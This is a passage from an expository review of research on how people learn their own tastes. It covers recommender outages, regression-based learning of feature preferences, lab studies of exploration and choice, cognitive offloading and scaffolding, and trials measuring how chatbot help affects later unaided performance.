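Rafieian and Zuo then made the recommender unavailable at random, with probability p in each round. When it was off, viewers chose for themselves. With p = 0.3, their counterfactual regret was about as low as that of self-explorers, while their actual regret stayed close to that of viewers who always had the recommender. In other words, being on their own 30% of the time recovered most of the learning and cost them little enjoyment. Some values of p beat full self-exploration on both measures. (The paper's appendix defines p the other way round, as the chance that the recommender is on, but its main text describes p = 0 as full dependence and p = 1 as full self-exploration.)

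This policy works only if viewers try a variety of options themselves, whereas in Chan's reserved rounds the robot made sure that the person tried every option. The simulated viewers used Thompson sampling to explore on their free evenings. Real people might rewatch an old favorite, ask a friend or open a different app, and the outages might annoy them enough to cancel.

Rafieian and Zuo suggest a long randomized field experiment to verify their findings. It would also show what people do when the recommender is off, which the MovieLens ratings can't show.

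### Telling two tastes apart

Della Lena and colleagues argue that people learn little about things that always come together, and the formula for linear regression explains why. The consumer in their model uses it to estimate her tastes, as a statistician would estimate the effect of each ingredient from a series of recipes. She learns in nearly the same way as the learner in Rafieian and Zuo's model, because regression gives the same answer as their updating rule for someone who starts with no information about her tastes.

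Let X be a table with a row for each experience and a column for each feature. The uncertainty of her estimates is then

Variance = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

Suppose a viewer wants to know how much she likes slow films and how much she likes subtitled ones, compared with ordinary films. She watches twelve. Ten are both slow and subtitled, one is only slow and one is only subtitled. Each feature appears in eleven films, and the two appear together in ten, so

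XᵀX = [11 10; 10 11]

(XᵀX)⁻¹ = (1/21) × [11 −10; −10 11]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The variance of each estimate is 11/21, or about 0.52 times the noise variance. If she had instead watched six films that were only slow and six that were only subtitled, XᵀX would be [6 0; 0 6] and each variance would be 1/6, or about 0.17. If her mood typically moves a rating by one star, her estimate of how much she likes slow films would typically be off by 0.72 stars in the first case and 0.41 in the second, after the same number of films.

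The same formula shows how well she can answer other questions about her taste. The variances in this table are in units of the noise variance.

| Films with both features | Only slow | Only subtitled | Variance for each taste | Variance for the two combined | Variance for the difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | No estimate possible | 0.08 | No estimate possible |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
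| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A viewer who has seen only slow subtitled films is the best of the four at predicting how much she will enjoy another one, but she can't tell whether she likes the slowness or the subtitles. If researchers tested her with the kind of film she usually watches, she would seem to know her preferences very well. They would have to offer her a slow film in her own language to discover that she doesn't know which feature she likes.

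She might not notice the gap either. The viewers in both models know exactly how uncertain they are, but people may not. *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, by Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, reports that personalization can make people overconfident.

The table also suggests why a modest amount of variety could be enough. Increasing the number of films that break the pattern from two to four, a third of the total, gets her more than two thirds of the way from 0.52 to 0.17. This may partly explain why choosing alone 30% of the time worked so well for Rafieian and Zuo's viewers, although their simulation had 51 features rather than two.

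Della Lena and colleagues prove that people learn fastest when they experience one feature at a time, with every feature appearing equally often, provided that each experience has the same overall size. The film example doesn't meet that condition, because a film with both features counts as a larger experience than a film with one, so complete separation isn't best there. Five films with only the first feature, five with only the second and two with both would give a variance of 0.16, slightly better than the even split.

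The −10 in the inverse matrix means that her two errors tend to go in opposite directions. If she gives slowness too much credit, she probably gives subtitles too little. A surprise about one feature therefore changes her opinion of the other, even if the film she has just seen doesn't have it. Della Lena and colleagues illustrate this with 680 real films, treating actors as the features and box office earnings as a measure of how much the public enjoyed each film. After *Thor: Ragnarok*, in which Cate Blanchett appeared, the estimates for Leonardo DiCaprio and Robert Downey Jr. fell. Neither was in the film, but past casting linked them to Blanchett. The example shows how the mechanism works but, as the researchers acknowledge, it isn't evidence that audiences think this way.

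### What the system shows next

If the viewer in the second row of the table watched another slow subtitled film as her thirteenth, the variance of each estimate would fall from 0.524 to 0.522. A slow film without subtitles would lower it to 0.34 for slowness and 0.38 for subtitles. The subtitles estimate improves even though the film has none, because she can better tell how much of her past enjoyment came from the slowness.

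Della Lena and colleagues prove a general version of this for a system that knows what someone has consumed but not what they like. Such a system slows the person's learning most by offering more of whatever combination of features already dominates their history (popularity-biased exposure). It speeds learning most, at least for the next step, by offering the combination that their history gives the least information about (correlation-breaking exposure). That combination may change after each step, so the system has to recalculate it. Sometimes the ideal combination would include a negative amount of a feature, such as subtitles in a film. That is impossible, so a real service would have to approximate it by offering features that the person has rarely had together.

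"Popularity" in this proof refers to one person's own history. Della Lena and colleagues compare it with lists such as Netflix's Top 10, but those lists reflect what other people watch. Someone who has seen only slow subtitled dramas would learn a lot about her own tastes from a list of blockbusters, because they differ from what she has watched. The list would slow learning mainly for people who already watch blockbusters.

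A company doesn't always profit from keeping its customers ignorant of their own tastes. Della Lena and colleagues analyze a monopolist that doesn't know what its customer likes and offers the same mix of goods twice. The monopolist earns more from the dominant combination if it expects the customer to be disappointed on average, and more from the correlation-breaking one if it expects a pleasant surprise. As an example of bundling that helps people discover something, they describe people who bought Microsoft Office for Word and found Excel more useful than they had expected. When customers misjudge their own tastes, the total value to buyer and seller in the model either stays the same or falls, because the seller ends up offering the wrong goods.

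### Recommendations that teach

Rafieian and Zuo's recommender is designed to pick the film the viewer will enjoy most, and anything the viewer learns is a side effect. Dzyabura and Hauser (2019), in *Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights*, assume that people learn how much they care about each attribute while they shop. After some test drives, a car buyer might realize that she undervalued trunk space and overvalued sunroofs. Each car she tries can therefore change her opinion of all the others, including those she hasn't driven. A recommender that takes this into account can help her search.

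Such a system may have reason to suggest a car that the buyer is unlikely to buy. If every car she has driven had both a large trunk and a sunroof, driving one with a large trunk but no sunroof could show her which of the two she wants. The system separates the two features for her benefit, and she learns about her own priorities because it chose what she tried.

The approach makes most sense when a bad choice has serious consequences and learning takes little effort. A test drive takes an hour, and the buyer may keep the car for ten years. Trying a film takes about as long as watching it, so a viewer would have to give up an evening for a film suggested mainly to teach her about her own tastes. As Rafieian and Zuo point out, Dzyabura and Hauser also leave out experience after the purchase, so the buyer in their model learns what she wants from inspecting cars but not from driving one to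 work every day.

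## Laboratory studies of how people discover their tastes

The learners in these models explore because someone programmed them to. Economists and psychologists have studied how much real people explore, and whether it matters that they make the choices themselves. Participants in these studies had no AI assistance, but the findings are relevant to the first claim in the argument, that people learn some preferences only by making their own choices and experiencing the results.

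### Fruits that people never tried

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, mention that one of them avoided celeriac, a root vegetable, until a few years earlier because she expected to dislike it. Then something led her to try it, and she liked it. She is probably still avoiding other vegetables she would enjoy. Plott hypothesized that people come to choose what they really want once they have enough experience, but she can't get that experience with foods she never eats.

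To study this, the three economists paid 646 people to play an online shopping game with ten imaginary fruits. In each round, a player could buy three or six units of food, depending on the group. Bread was always available and worth 65 points a unit. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, drawn separately for each player, and was available in a quarter or half of the rounds. Players saw only a starting guess of each fruit's value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. Buying one unit revealed the true value. The game lasted 10 or 20 rounds, and players exchanged their points for money.

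Suppose a fruit is worth 75 points but the starting guess is 55. A player who trusts the guess buys bread, misses out on 10 points with every unit, and never learns that the guess was too low. If the guess is too high, she buys the fruit and discovers the mistake immediately. Experience therefore corrects optimistic errors more often than pessimistic ones. Players' average error was close to zero at the start, but by round 20 they underrated the fruits they hadn't tried by about 15 points.

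Nearly all the goods in the 20-round game were on sale at some point, but players had tried about 87% of them by the end. Half the players had tried everything, compared with 16% in the 10-round game. Players had mostly stopped trying new fruits well before the end, and three quarters of those in the longer game tried nothing new in the last five rounds. Yet 42% had missed at least one fruit that was better than bread. Players were most likely to miss fruits that were rarely on sale, had low starting guesses, or competed with more valuable goods.

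Players lost little through this ignorance. In round 20, they earned 95.4% of what they could have with full knowledge of their values. Some of the shortfall probably came from carelessness, because in 21% of all choices players bought something they knew to be worth less than another good on sale. The stakes were also low by design, since no fruit was worth over 15 points more than bread. Delaney and colleagues expect bigger problems with houses, jobs and life partners, where even one trial takes a lot of time or money.

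Stopping early makes sense when a game is about to end, so the experiment alone can't show that people would stop exploring too soon in ordinary life. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) argue that some tastes would remain undiscovered anyway, because trying something new means giving up something else. In their theory, people are less likely to learn their tastes if they are impatient, risk averse or poor, and less likely to learn about goods that are expensive or come only in large quantities. People eventually settle into stable choices, but may not have found what they like best.

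An assistant that learned only from such a player's last few rounds could keep buying bread for her indefinitely. But if it could buy one unit of each fruit the first time it appeared, she would soon know her values better than most players who chose for themselves. We therefore shouldn't assume that people who choose unaided know their own preferences perfectly. However, the game can't show whether choosing for oneself helps people learn their tastes, because players didn't have to taste anything or interpret their feelings. The software displayed a fruit's value as soon as they bought it.

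### Fifty minutes of music

In *Learning by consuming in the lab* (Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues, 2026), 140 people, mostly university students, listened to real music. In each of 50 rounds, they picked one of four styles, heard a one-minute piece the computer drew from that style, and rated it out of 10. About half chose among familiar styles such as pop/rock and classical. The others chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia, which few of them were likely to know.

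Both groups explored most in the first 12 rounds or so. After that, listeners in the familiar group concentrated more on their favorites, while those in the unfamiliar group mainly moved away from Asian music, which they liked least on average. About half of the unfamiliar group spread their choices so evenly that they seemed to be choosing at random throughout. These listeners may not have worked out what they liked, or they may have wanted variety, since enjoyment of a style tended to fall with repetition.

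Among people listening to unfamiliar music, those who explored widely at the start enjoyed the session no more than those who explored less. Both gave an average rating of 4.87. The wide explorers had spent more time on music they turned out to dislike, and 50 minutes may have been too short to make up for that. In the familiar group, wide explorers gave slightly higher ratings, averaging 5.68 compared with 5.43.

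The familiar group may also be a real example of the pessimism in the fruit game. Before the experiment, these listeners had played classical music and jazz the least, yet they enjoyed them almost as much as pop/rock. This evidence is limited because Lévy-Garboua and colleagues inferred people's expectations from how often they had listened to each style, and people may avoid jazz for reasons other than expecting to dislike it. The ratings also came disproportionately from listeners who kept choosing those styles.

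Seeing other people's opinions can make people explore less. In an experiment described by Research Features, a publication that summarizes academic work, teenagers chose between popular songs and songs by new artists. Those who saw earlier listeners' average ratings before choosing spent less time on the new artists. An assistant that relies on such ratings could have a similar effect.

The listeners learned from pieces a computer had selected, but they always picked the style themselves. A comparison group that heard the same music without picking the style would have shown whether that choice made a difference.

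### Does choosing make preferences more stable?

Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment with annoying noises included people who heard noises they had not chosen. After 45 comparisons, everyone rated the noises, and the researchers counted how often people's choices had contradicted these ratings.

The group that had heard noises without choosing contradicted its final ratings in 35% of the first nine choices and 21% of the last nine. If this reflects learning, people who begin with someone else's selections can catch up fairly quickly once they choose for themselves. Part of the improvement may be due to timing, because the last choices were made closest in time to the ratings. The evidence that hard choices settle preferences fastest is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Students who had faced trade-offs made fewer contradictory choices than those who had faced easy choices, but no planned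 comparison of the groups' total contradictions was statistically significant.

The groups did differ clearly in confidence. Students whose early choices had an obviously better option were the most confident later, and those who had faced trade-offs were the least. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that easy choices gave people a false sense of knowing what they wanted. This could matter for assistants that do most of the work and then ask for approval. If an assistant shows the newcomer one excellent restaurant and two poor ones, she can choose without deciding how much she cares about price or noise. She may then feel more certain of her taste without having learned much about it.

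Two further studies looked more directly at choosing. In one, 182 students either chose between two products, such as microwaves or bicycles, or only read about them. They then estimated how important each feature was to the average student, rather than to themselves, and gave a range around each estimate. Those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges, though the difference was marginally significant. The gap shrank after everyone read about a third product.

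In the other study, 39 students made 12 choices among microwaves, this time for themselves. Their choices contradicted their final ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. The study had no comparison group that saw the microwaves without choosing, so the improvement could have come from seeing the same microwaves repeatedly.

Such studies also can't easily show whether people are constructing a preference or discovering one. Della Lena and colleagues show that someone with fixed tastes can make shifting, inconsistent evaluations while learning what they like from experiences whose features usually occur together. In Hoeffler and Ariely's first study, louder noises nearly always paid more, so some students may have had a fixed dislike of loudness that they couldn't yet separate from their liking for money.

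People may learn more about their tastes from seeing the results of their choices than from practice in choosing. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker on a well-known inconsistency in how people choose between gambles. Repeating the choices reduced the inconsistency only when people also saw how their gambles turned out. People who let an assistant choose for them but experience the result themselves may therefore keep the more useful source of learning, at least for tastes they already have.

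### Liking something because one chose it

If people construct a preference by choosing, though, experiencing someone else's pick may not be enough to form one. Since 1956, psychologists have used the free-choice method to test whether choosing shapes preferences. A participant rates a set of items, chooses between two that they rated about equally, and rates everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls, an effect called spreading. The traditional explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good, so they persuade themselves that they chose well.

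Ratings of the chosen and rejected items can spread apart even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose half the participants' true liking is 6 out of 10 for painting A and 4 for painting B, and the other half's is the reverse. Ratings are imprecise, and everyone happens to rate both paintings 5 at first. They then choose the one they prefer, and their second ratings are accurate. The chosen painting rises by one point and the rejected one falls by one. The choice revealed which painting each person already preferred, but the ratings look as if choosing had changed their minds.

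*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) identified this flaw and demonstrated it with a control. Some participants rated the items twice before choosing, and their ratings of the items they later chose had already risen the second time, before the choice could have had any effect. The paper also offered a mathematical proof. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi) showed that the proof was incorrect as stated, although a version of it holds in a particular case. The flaw is still real, because the experiment demonstrates it without relying on the proof.

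Researchers can correct for it by subtracting the spreading found in people who choose last. A small effect remains, which one review put at 0.26 standard deviations on average. Enisman and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion. The effect may not require much practice at making decisions, since *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments on it with 189 infants who were too young to talk.

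But choosing doesn't seem to have this effect everywhere. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested it with gambles for real money. Participants first chose between a target gamble and an alternative that was plainly better or plainly worse. The alternative was assigned at random, which determined whether a sensible person would choose the target or reject it. Participants then chose between the target and a new gamble, with a trade-off between risk and reward. Over eight such choices, people who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, and people who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The analysis covered 586 people, fewer than the 650 the researchers had sought in order to detect a small effect, but the difference was close to zero.

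The gambles had exact odds and prizes, so they were harder to reinterpret than a vacation or a painting. The first choices were also so easy that nobody had to weigh anything. If choosing shapes preferences because it makes people compare what they would gain and give up, this experiment left out the step that would shape them. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say they didn't test whether choices with trade-offs change preferences. The result suggests that an assistant can take over obvious choices with little harm to people's knowledge of what they want.

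### Coming to prefer a rejected option

People can also change their preferences because they wrongly believe they made a choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in some trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed only about a third of the swaps, even counting those who mentioned a suspicion at the end. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen a face they had just turned down.

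Later, participants saw the same pairs again. When there had been no swap, they chose the same face 93% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 57% of the time, and 44% if they hadn't noticed the swap. People with weak preferences were probably less likely to notice, which may account for some of the difference between 57% and 44%. But the experimenters assigned the swaps at random, so weak preferences can't explain the fall from 93% to 57%. Participants also gave the rejected faces higher ratings at the end, when they saw each photograph on its own.

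Participants may have come to like the photograph as much from holding and defending it as from believing they had picked it. The experiment still shows that people can come to like something they wrongly believe they chose. In the vacation experiment, by contrast, ratings didn't rise when a computer made the choice. The newcomer knows that her assistant booked the restaurant, so she may not come to like it more, as she might have if she had picked it herself. She might if the assistant described the booking as her own decision, or if she had to explain to a friend why she "chose" the place.

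People who lose that extra liking don't necessarily know themselves less well. The preferences of Johansson's participants shifted toward faces they had rejected moments earlier, so their new preferences were no better a guide to what they had originally found attractive. The loss is more serious when someone has no earlier taste to return to and has to compare options to form a preference at all. The corrected free-choice experiments show that choosing can affect such preferences, but they mostly measure small changes in ratings. They don't show that someone who lets an assistant choose a career or an apartment would end up with less settled priorities than someone who decided alone.

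## What research on memory and teaching says about help given too early

Psychologists and education researchers have often compared people who got help at the start of a task with people who got it later or never, using the same unaided test for everyone. Few studies of preferences have done this. Research on memory and teaching therefore provides more evidence on the timing of help, but it measures how well people learn facts, skills and concepts rather than their own tastes.

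### Letting a tool do the remembering

In *Cognitive Offloading*, the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert propose that whether people offload mental work onto outside aids depends partly on how good they believe their own memory and reasoning to be. *Get the unbalance right* describes evidence that people with less confidence in their performance offload more. It also reports that people tend to offload more than they need to, and that they offload more if an earlier task allowed it.

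Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin found a similar habit with internet searches. They asked people hard trivia questions, letting one group use Google while the other relied on memory. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose whether to use Google. According to PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory*, 30% of those who had used Google earlier didn't try to answer a single easy question from memory.

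*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) measured how such help affects memory. In the study, 172 students copied arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. They could see the original or their own copy, but not both at once. Students who looked back often could rely on the screen and remember little at a time. Half the students had to wait two seconds before each look at the original, which encouraged them to memorize more.

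The students who didn't have to wait looked at each original 3.6 times on average, compared with 2.3 for those who did. They also finished sooner, in 49 seconds rather than 55, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time. But in a surprise test later in the session, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for those who had to wait.

A later experiment in the same paper suggests that the loss depends on what people are trying to do. Some students had to copy one picture at a time, so they relied on the screen as much as possible. On the memory test, they placed 1.8 pictures correctly if they hadn't expected it and 4.2 if they had. Students who could copy as they liked placed 4.7 without a warning and 5.2 with one. The warning made up for most of the loss, but it also eliminated the time savings from offloading. Students who copied one picture at a time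 took 35 seconds per arrangement without a warning and 45 with one, which was about as long as students who could copy as they liked took.

Offloading can also free people to learn something else. In a 2015 study by Storm and Stone, people studied a list of words, and some saved it to a computer before studying another list. Those who had saved the first list remembered more of the second. Whether someone learns less overall therefore depends partly on how they use the attention they free up. The newcomer whose assistant books her dinners might use the time to find out which neighborhoods or people she likes.

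Storing information outside one's own memory also lets someone else change it. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers secretly added items to what people had stored. People rarely noticed, and often came to remember the added items as real. This resembles the experiment with swapped photographs, in which people defended choices they hadn't made. An assistant's incorrect notes about what its user likes might have a similar effect, but the study tested memory, not preferences.

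### Making practice harder

The psychologist Robert Bjork distinguishes performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, a lasting change that shows up later or on a new task. A change to practice can improve one and harm the other, as in the copying experiment, where the faster students remembered less. So how well someone does with help is poor evidence of what they have learned.

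Several kinds of difficulty slow people down but help them later. In experiments that Slamecka and Graf published in 1978, people either read a pair of words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and came up with the second word themselves. They remembered words better when they had produced them. In a 2007 meta-analysis of 86 studies, Bertsch and colleagues estimated this "generation effect" at about 0.40 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who produced the words would do better than about two thirds of those who only read them.

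Spreading study over time also helps. In 2006, Cepeda and colleagues reviewed hundreds of experiments and found that people recalled about 47% of the material after spaced study and 37% after studying it all at once.

Varied practice can help people handle situations they haven't met. In a 1978 experiment by Kerr and Booth, some eight-year-olds practiced throwing beanbags at a target three feet away, while others practiced at two and four feet. When everyone threw from three feet, the children who had never practiced at that distance did better. Later studies of varied practice have had mixed results.

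### Solving problems before instruction

These experiments mostly concern small tasks. Manu Kapur has studied the same idea with larger tasks in schools, and describes it in *Learning from Productive Failure* (2015). Students first work on a problem that requires a concept they haven't been taught, and usually fail to solve it. A teacher then explains the concept, ideally by comparing the students' attempts with the correct solution. The attempt is supposed to remind students of what they already know, show them what they are missing, and direct their attention to the important parts of the explanation.

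A meta-analysis of 53 studies (166 comparisons) tested whether students learn more when they try problems before instruction rather than after it. Students who tried the problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on tests of understanding and of transfer to new problems (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). On tests of carrying out a procedure, the order made almost no difference (−0.03). The benefit was larger when teachers built their explanations on the students' attempts.

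The 0.36 estimate may be unreliable. In about half of the comparisons, researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and the groups differed in more than the order of the lesson. The search for studies also covered only articles that cited Kapur's work on productive failure. A correction for unpublished studies raised the estimate to 0.87, but such corrections usually shrink an effect, so 0.36 is probably the safer figure.

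Both groups in these studies got an explanation, so the results support delaying help but not withholding it. A student who never got an explanation would have had only a failed attempt to learn from.

### When difficulty gets in the way

Bjork calls a difficulty desirable only if the learner knows enough to overcome it, and young children often don't. In the same meta-analysis, students in second to fifth grade did better when instruction came first, and so did students learning general skills such as how to design a fair experiment.

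Fyfe, DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson (2014), in *An alternative time for telling*, studied 122 second- and third-graders who were learning what the equals sign means. Many children think it means "write the answer here", so they struggle with problems that have numbers on both sides. Those who heard an explanation before trying such problems learned more than those who heard it afterwards. They also used better methods and gave better explanations while they worked. The children who tried the problems first spent much of their practice on incorrect methods.

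*Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* reports two randomized experiments with Year 5 pupils, aged about ten, learning about the energy efficiency of lights. In the first, with 64 pupils, those who got instruction first did better on problems like the ones in the lesson, but no better on new kinds. In the second, which used more complex material, the pupils who got instruction first did better on both.

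Chen and Kalyuga (2019) reviewed studies in which students received instruction either before or after trying to solve problems. They suggested that the better order depends on how complex the material is, what kind of knowledge is involved, and how much students already know. One explanation is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A beginner facing a problem with many connected parts may use all of that capacity to search for a solution and have none left to work out why it is correct.

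Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that support that benefits beginners may stop helping as they improve, and may even make them learn less. An experienced student has to read an explanation she doesn't need and fit it together with what she already knows. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 60 studies of this "expertise reversal effect", with almost 6,000 participants, and found that it holds on average. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* discusses their results for teachers.

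### Giving help and taking it away

A teacher has to decide when to help and when to stop. In 1976, David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" for teaching in which a tutor lets learners do as much as they can and steps in when they get stuck. They studied a tutor who worked this way with children aged three to five, helping them build a pyramid from wooden blocks.

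Wood, Bruner and Ross argued that learners must be able to recognize a solution before they can produce one. *Intended Learning Outcomes and Assessment of Computer-Based Scaffolding* applies this to students learning to argue from evidence, who first need to understand what makes an argument good. A program that gives everyone the same hints forever lacks all three features of scaffolding described in a later review by van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen: the help fits what the learner can currently do, it fades, and responsibility passes to the learner.

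Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on tutoring software that gives hints and step-by-step feedback, call the choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma". According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, less help makes students produce knowledge themselves but may leave them "floundering, frustrated and wasting time". More help gives them information they wouldn't have come up with, but may reduce their engagement or keep them from forming lasting memories. Koedinger and Aleven want researchers to work out how much help is best for a given goal and level of knowledge, which they regard as an open problem.

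Letting learners decide when to get help doesn't solve the problem. *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation* cites research showing that many students who choose their own support struggle to monitor their learning. In a study of one tutoring program, researchers classed 72% of students' actions as unproductive ways of seeking help. Some students don't ask for a hint after several mistakes, and the offloading experiments suggest that others use help they don't need.

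The evidence for fading, or gradually withdrawing support, is weak. The largest meta-analysis, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), combined 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Scaffolding improved learning by 0.46 standard deviations on average. The size of the benefit didn't depend on whether the support changed over time, or on the rule for changing it.

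Smaller analyses had found differences, though not always in favor of fading. In *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2015), Belland, Walker and colleagues found larger benefits when support stayed in place than when it faded on a fixed schedule. In an analysis of 35 studies, *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, they also reported that support adjusted to students' performance worked better than support that faded on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule may remove help before some students are ready. In *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, Pavlik and Koedinger point to benefits from software that shows students worked examples and removes the solved steps as each student improves.

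These meta-analyses compare programs from different experiments, and programs with fading may differ from those without it in many other ways, so they can't rule out that fading helps in particular cases. But they give little support to the idea that help must fade for people to learn. One possible reason is that students who use scaffolding still do much of the work, so the result may not apply to an assistant that does all of it.

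### What changes when there is no right answer

A teacher can tell a student whether she solved a fraction problem correctly, but nobody can grade the newcomer's belief that she dislikes noisy restaurants, so her feedback is how much she enjoys her evenings.

This makes early help less of a threat to the newcomer's tastes than to a student's arithmetic. A student who copies an answer may never find out whether she could have worked it out, but the newcomer finds out whether she likes a meal by eating it, whoever booked it. But she has no teacher to correct her mistakes. If she blames the noise for an evening that dull company spoiled, she may avoid lively restaurants for years. Productive failure relies on an explanation after the attempt, and nobody else can explain her tastes to her with a teacher's authority.

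The research on varied practice probably applies best to learning one's own tastes. Variety helps people tell their tastes apart, as with the slow and subtitled films, even when there is no right answer. An assistant could supply that variety.

Memory matters for tastes too, because someone who can't remember what she ate, or how much she enjoyed it, can't learn much from it. If an assistant keeps the record, the newcomer may pay less attention, as the students did when they could look back at the pictures. The students' results also suggest that she may notice more about each dinner if she knows a friend will visit and ask for recommendations. Grinschgl and colleagues didn't study tastes, though, and an enjoyable evening is probably more memorable than the position of a picture on a grid.

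Generation could help if the newcomer predicted how much she would enjoy a restaurant before going. She would have to recall earlier dinners and decide what mattered about them, and after the meal she could see how far off she was. She could do this even if the assistant had picked the restaurant. But the prediction might influence her enjoyment, since people who expect to like something may look for reasons to like it.

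The comparison is harder to make when a person has no settled preference. Someone who produces the word "fast" from a cue is remembering a word the experimenter chose, but someone asked whether she would rather have a short commute or a large apartment may be forming the preference as she answers. She might remember her answer better because she produced it, and repeat it more consistently, but that wouldn't make it a better answer for her.

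The benefit of effort is the least certain to carry over. Making a task harder helps only when it makes people do the kind of thinking they will need later. Struggling with a restaurant's booking page takes effort but teaches the newcomer nothing about her tastes. Deciding how much extra to pay for a quiet table might teach her something, though Hoeffler and Ariely's evidence for this was weak. Their students felt surest after easy choices. Similarly, people in memory studies by Bjork and others often believe they have learned more from easier practice when they have learned less. A user's confidence that an assistant has taught her what she likes is therefore not good evidence that it has.

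The findings about beginners matter most for tastes that require skill, such as a taste for skiing. Someone new to wine or opera may likewise need a person to point out what to notice before she can form a view, and this early help adds to her experience.

A tutor can fade help by withdrawing hints when a student gets the answers right. An assistant would need a different signal. It could compare the newcomer's predictions with her later ratings, and leave more of the choosing to her as her predictions became more accurate. This would take a few weeks with restaurants but years with careers, and most people don't choose enough careers to improve their predictions much.

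Judgments are closer to what students learn in school, at least when someone can check them. The newcomer can find out whether a restaurant is overpriced by comparing it with others, so practice, correction and fading could all work much as they do with fractions. With a moral question, a teacher can point out a contradiction or a missed consideration, but can't provide an answer key. Trying Ethiopian food shows someone whether they like it, but experience doesn't settle a moral question that way. A person who gives to the charity an adviser recommended may feel good about it even if they would have disagreed with the adviser's reasons. The research on teaching suggests they would understand those reasons better if they tried the question first, but it provides little evidence about whether their values would be more their own.

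## Randomized trials of AI help followed by a test without it

Most research on memory and teaching predates chatbots that can answer almost any school question in seconds. Researchers have since run randomized trials in which some people do a task with a chatbot, others do it alone, and everyone then takes the same test without help.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and people could skip any problem without penalty.

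People who had started with the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Much of this gap may come from whom the researchers excluded. They left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure everyone in the analysis could do basic fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with the chatbot.

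By a rough calculation, if the two groups started out equally able, about 44 of the 185 people left in the chatbot group would have failed the checks without the chatbot. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the other 141 must have solved about 75% of them, almost exactly the same share as the people who worked alone. Assuming that the 44 solved none is extreme, but it shows that the exclusions could account for the entire gap.

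Liu and colleagues corrected the problem in a second trial with 667 people. Everyone tried three easy problems before anyone got the chatbot, and the researchers used their results to decide whom to exclude. They excluded similar shares of the two groups, 12% and 13%. People working alone had a sidebar with worked solutions they had already seen, so both groups lost something from the screen before the test.

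The gap then shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. People who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who hadn't, or roughly one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. They skipped 10% of the problems, compared with 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The better-controlled trial is evidence of a small loss in performance, but it doesn't show that access to AI made people give up more often overall.

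In the third trial, 201 people read pairs of short texts on the same subject and answered questions about how one author would respond to the other. People who had used the chatbot for five questions got 76% of the next three right without it, compared with 89% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 8% of those three questions, compared with 1%, where a skip meant any answer given in under five seconds. Both differences were statistically significant. This task is closer to forming a judgment than adding fractions is, because readers have to follow a disagreement. But every question had one correct answer, and nobody asked readers which author they agreed with.

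### Answers and hints

After the second fractions trial, 61% of the chatbot group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Another 27% had asked for hints or clarification. They solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who had worked alone.

People chose how to use the chatbot, so these figures don't prove that answers do harm and hints don't. Someone who wants to finish quickly may ask for answers and also try less hard on the test. The groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but those problems are a poor measure of patience or skill with harder fractions.

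The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the chatbot, and they solved 89% of the final problems. That is 12 percentage points more than the people who never had access to it, although both groups had worked without AI. The people who ignored the chatbot were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, and there could be similar differences between those who took answers and those who took hints.

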